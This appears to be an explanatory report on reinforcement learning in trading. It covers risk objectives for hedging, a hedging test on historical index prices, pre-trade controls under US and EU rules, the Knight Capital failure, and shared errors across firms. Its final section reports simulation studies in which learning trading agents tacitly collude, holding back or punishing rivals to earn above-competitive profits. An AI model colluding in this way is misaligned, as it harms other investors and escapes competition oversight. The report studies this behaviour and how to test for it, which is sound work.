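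Many desks express that choice as expected shortfall, also called CVaR. Training can then maximise the average result in, say, the worst 5% of runs. As with a total limit on low glucose, the policy needs the running total as an input, which here is its profit or loss so far. At the same share price, a desk that has lost £2 million may need a different hedge from one that has gained £2 million.

A trading desk that changes its attitude to risk normally has to train a new policy. Cherrat and colleagues instead train a network to predict the whole range of results and apply the risk measure afterwards. In their simulations, one of their methods, policy search, came within 2% of reference solutions.

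A CVaR objective still needs a separate position limit. Suppose a trade makes £3 on average and loses £20 on average in its worst 5% of runs. With 90% of the weight on the average and 10% on the worst runs, the trade scores 0.9 × £3 − 0.1 × £20 = £0.70. A trade twice as large scores £1.40, and one a thousand times as large scores £700, so the largest position the firm allows always scores highest. In a real market, a large enough trade would worsen its own price, but Cherrat and colleagues, like many others in the field, assume that the trader doesn't move prices.

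### A hedging test on nine years of prices

In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) tested a learned hedging policy on real S&P 500 option prices from 2015 to 2023. The portfolio held one call option and a short position in the index, and the policy adjusted the short position daily for 21 trading days. For each test year, Zernikov trained the policy on data that ended two years earlier and used the year in between to select the model. The reward penalised each day's loss and gave almost no credit for gains. Zernikov compared the policy with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to calculate a hedge, updated daily with current prices.

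The table shows five of the nine years. Downside variance measures the spread of bad results only, while ordinary variance measures the spread of all results. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Year | Reward, compared with formula | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | **+1.95** | **−55%** | −16% |
| 2020 | −0.50 | **−49%** | −1% |
| 2021 | **+1.67** | **−36%** | +15% |
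| 2022 | **−1.91** | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | +0.10 | **−15%** | **+69%** |

Downside variance fell significantly in seven of the nine years. CVaR over the worst 5% of results was better than the formula's in every year, but the difference was significant only in 2021. This is unsurprising because a year contains only about twelve separate 21-day periods and several options can share one, so the worst 5% of results may come from one or two bad months.

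The policy had learned to short less of the index than the formula recommends. When the index falls, traders usually expect larger price swings, which makes options more valuable and offsets part of the call's loss, so a smaller short position is enough. In 2022 the index fell by 19.9% and this offset almost disappeared. On the days when the index and the call both fell, the learned hedge recovered 92% of the call's average loss, while the formula's hedge recovered about 101%. This is an example of distribution shift, because the relationship the policy had learned from its training data had weakened.

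Zernikov set trading costs to zero. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (Lucius, Koch and colleagues, 2025) included costs and position limits in a related task. Only one of its policies had a Sharpe ratio statistically distinguishable from zero on the test data, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for holding a fund that tracks the index.

None of these studies traded real money, and there is little public evidence about live use. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), refers to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" but does not say how much of it is reinforcement learning. Firms have an obvious reason to keep a profitable policy secret, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about how many firms use one.

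### Checks between the policy and the market

A firm can enforce limits on a program's orders with ordinary software between the policy and the exchange:

- A size check rejects any order above a maximum number of shares or a maximum value.
- A price check, or price collar, rejects orders too far from the current market price.
- Credit and position limits reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a set exposure.
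- A message limit caps how many orders the program can send, change or cancel.
- A kill switch cancels the orders still waiting in the market.

Exchanges add circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too quickly.

Size checks on individual orders are not enough. Suppose the limit is 5,000 shares per order and someone enters a parent order for 5 million shares instead of 50,000. An execution program can split it into 1,000 child orders of 5,000 shares, each of which passes the check. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders.

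The US and the EU both require checks of this kind. The US rule is Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The EU rule is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6.

| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system | investment firms that use algorithmic trading |
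| Single orders | reject wrong prices, wrong sizes and apparent duplicates | price collars; maximum value and volume |
| Exposure | credit or capital thresholds for each customer and the whole firm | market and credit risk limits |
| Repetition | checks may cover a short period as well as single orders | message limits; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a named person restarts the system |
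| Kill switch | not mentioned | immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | real-time alerts within five seconds |
| Yearly review | chief executive certifies the controls | self-assessment that senior management approves |

Neither rule sets a numerical limit on order size or loss. Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds, which firms choose themselves. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, which summarizes findings by the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists unreasonable capital and credit thresholds among firms' current failings.

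RTS 6 addresses open positions more directly than the US rule does. Its kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders, so firms must also plan how to manage the positions that remain and be able to shut down without disrupting the market. Before releasing a new algorithm, they must set limits on its positions, its orders and the number of markets it trades in, much like the first stage of a staged release.

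A trader under pressure may want to raise a limit. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn the trader but allow an override, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override alone. Changing a hard block should involve the risk and compliance departments. ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. That advice would be hard to reconcile with a policy that learns continuously from live trading. ESMA confirms that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act.

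A firm can also put a safety filter on a learned hedger. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines CVaR training with a control barrier function that limits positions and how fast they change. Such a filter suits hedging because the next position is the current one plus the trade, so the filter doesn't have to predict how a body or a chemical reaction will respond, as it might in medical or industrial control. The filter also records which limit caused each intervention, so an auditor can see the reason for it. Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits whenever the filter could find a trade that satisfied all of them. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the markets were synthetic.

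### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Such checks also matter for trading programs that don't use reinforcement learning. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how its order router, SMARS, which used no reinforcement learning, lost the firm more than $460 million.

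| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth; nobody checks |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails that mention "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acts on them |
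| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending child orders without stopping |

The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that signal started the old function, which no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

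The average trade was about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would have stopped almost nothing, but a limit on total exposure would have worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to any automatic block. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in the first second.

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but did not adequately check the orders that came out, for example by comparing them with the orders that went in. A learned execution policy also needs a check on its output, because a check on the parent order cannot catch a fault in the program that splits it. The last check therefore has to come after the last component that can create an order.

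Human override also failed, although senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. The monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged under the heavy volume. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while SMARS kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth. Detection took little of the time budget for override, and diagnosis used up the rest. An automatic stop would have made diagnosis less urgent, because it can act when a firm passes its limit, whatever the cause of the fault.

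After Knight stopped SMARS, it still had more than $6 billion of positions to close. The prices of 37 stocks had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some other traders paid too much for shares and others sold them for too little. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

### When every firm keeps to its limit

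Limits on each firm do not limit the combined effect of their trades. Suppose 20 funds each own £50 million of the same share, and each has a rule to sell everything if the price falls by 5%. If every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, one fund's sale lowers it by 0.5%. When all 20 follow their rule and sell, the price falls by another 10%, which may trigger the limits of other funds that set theirs at a lower price.

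Learned policies could make this more likely. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well with individually naive traders as long as their errors are independent, but policies trained on similar data may share their errors. Twenty policies that each wrongly decided to sell on one day in 100 would practically never all do so on the same day if their errors were independent, but 20 copies of one model would all do so on one day in 100. Zernikov's result suggests how a shared error might arise, because other desks that trained on the same decade of index prices could have learned the same undersized hedge before 2022.

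Training in a simulator without market impact cannot reveal this problem, and tightening limits in a crisis may make it worse. Under RTS 6, firms must adjust their risk limits as prices and liquidity change. This is prudent for each firm, but if they all tighten their limits at once, they may all have to sell at once.

An exchange can respond better because it sees everyone's orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility and for suspending a member's access. A trading pause gives buyers time to return and people time to find errors, but it also prevents anyone who needs to sell or adjust a hedge from doing so.

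### Collusion without an agreement

Reinforcement-learning traders might also come to cooperate at everyone else's expense. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises the main experiment on this in financial markets, by Dou and colleagues (2025). In their simulations, reinforcement-learning traders with private information about a security's value learned to react too weakly to it, and so earned more than competition would allow. They had no agreement or means of communication, and prices became less informative.

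A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why traders profit from buying less. Two traders know that a £100 share will be worth £110 tomorrow. The price rises by £1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Price paid | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | £106.67 | £11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | £105.00 | £12,500 |
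| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2,500 and 3,750 | £106.25 | £9,375 and £14,063 |

A trader who competes while the other holds back earns an extra £1,563 once. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the first trader loses £1,389 on every later occasion, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make the move unprofitable. Position limits don't prevent both traders from holding back, because traders who hold back take smaller positions than traders who compete.

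Dou and colleagues found two ways for such profits to arise. One is punishment of this kind, which appeared only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. The other, which they call "artificial stupidity", is a bias that all the traders acquire because they learn in the same way, and it persisted even in efficient markets.

The second kind is arguably a failure to learn rather than collusion, since a more capable rival could profit by trading more aggressively, and real markets contain many rivals. But it harms other investors just as much for as long as the bias lasts. Cont and Xiong's study of competing market makers, cited in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), also found that learning programs kept the gap between buying and selling prices above the competitive level.

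Another doubt is whether real programs would have time to learn this behaviour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a modern algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is about half a year of US trading days at one decision a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for one period. But the simulated market was very different from a stock exchange, with two identical firms selling goods to customers whose demand was perfectly predictable. All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it does not show that learning traders collude in real markets.

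Competition law usually depends on finding an agreement, and here there is none. The surveillance that RTS 6 requires is also of limited use, because each firm looks for manipulation only in its own trading and that of its clients. A firm could instead test a policy before release by running it against copies of itself, forcing one copy to compete hard and watching how the others respond. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar test on pricing programs, in which a forced price cut led to retaliation. Such a test can detect retaliation but would miss a shared bias, since biased policies avoid competing hard whether or not another policy does.
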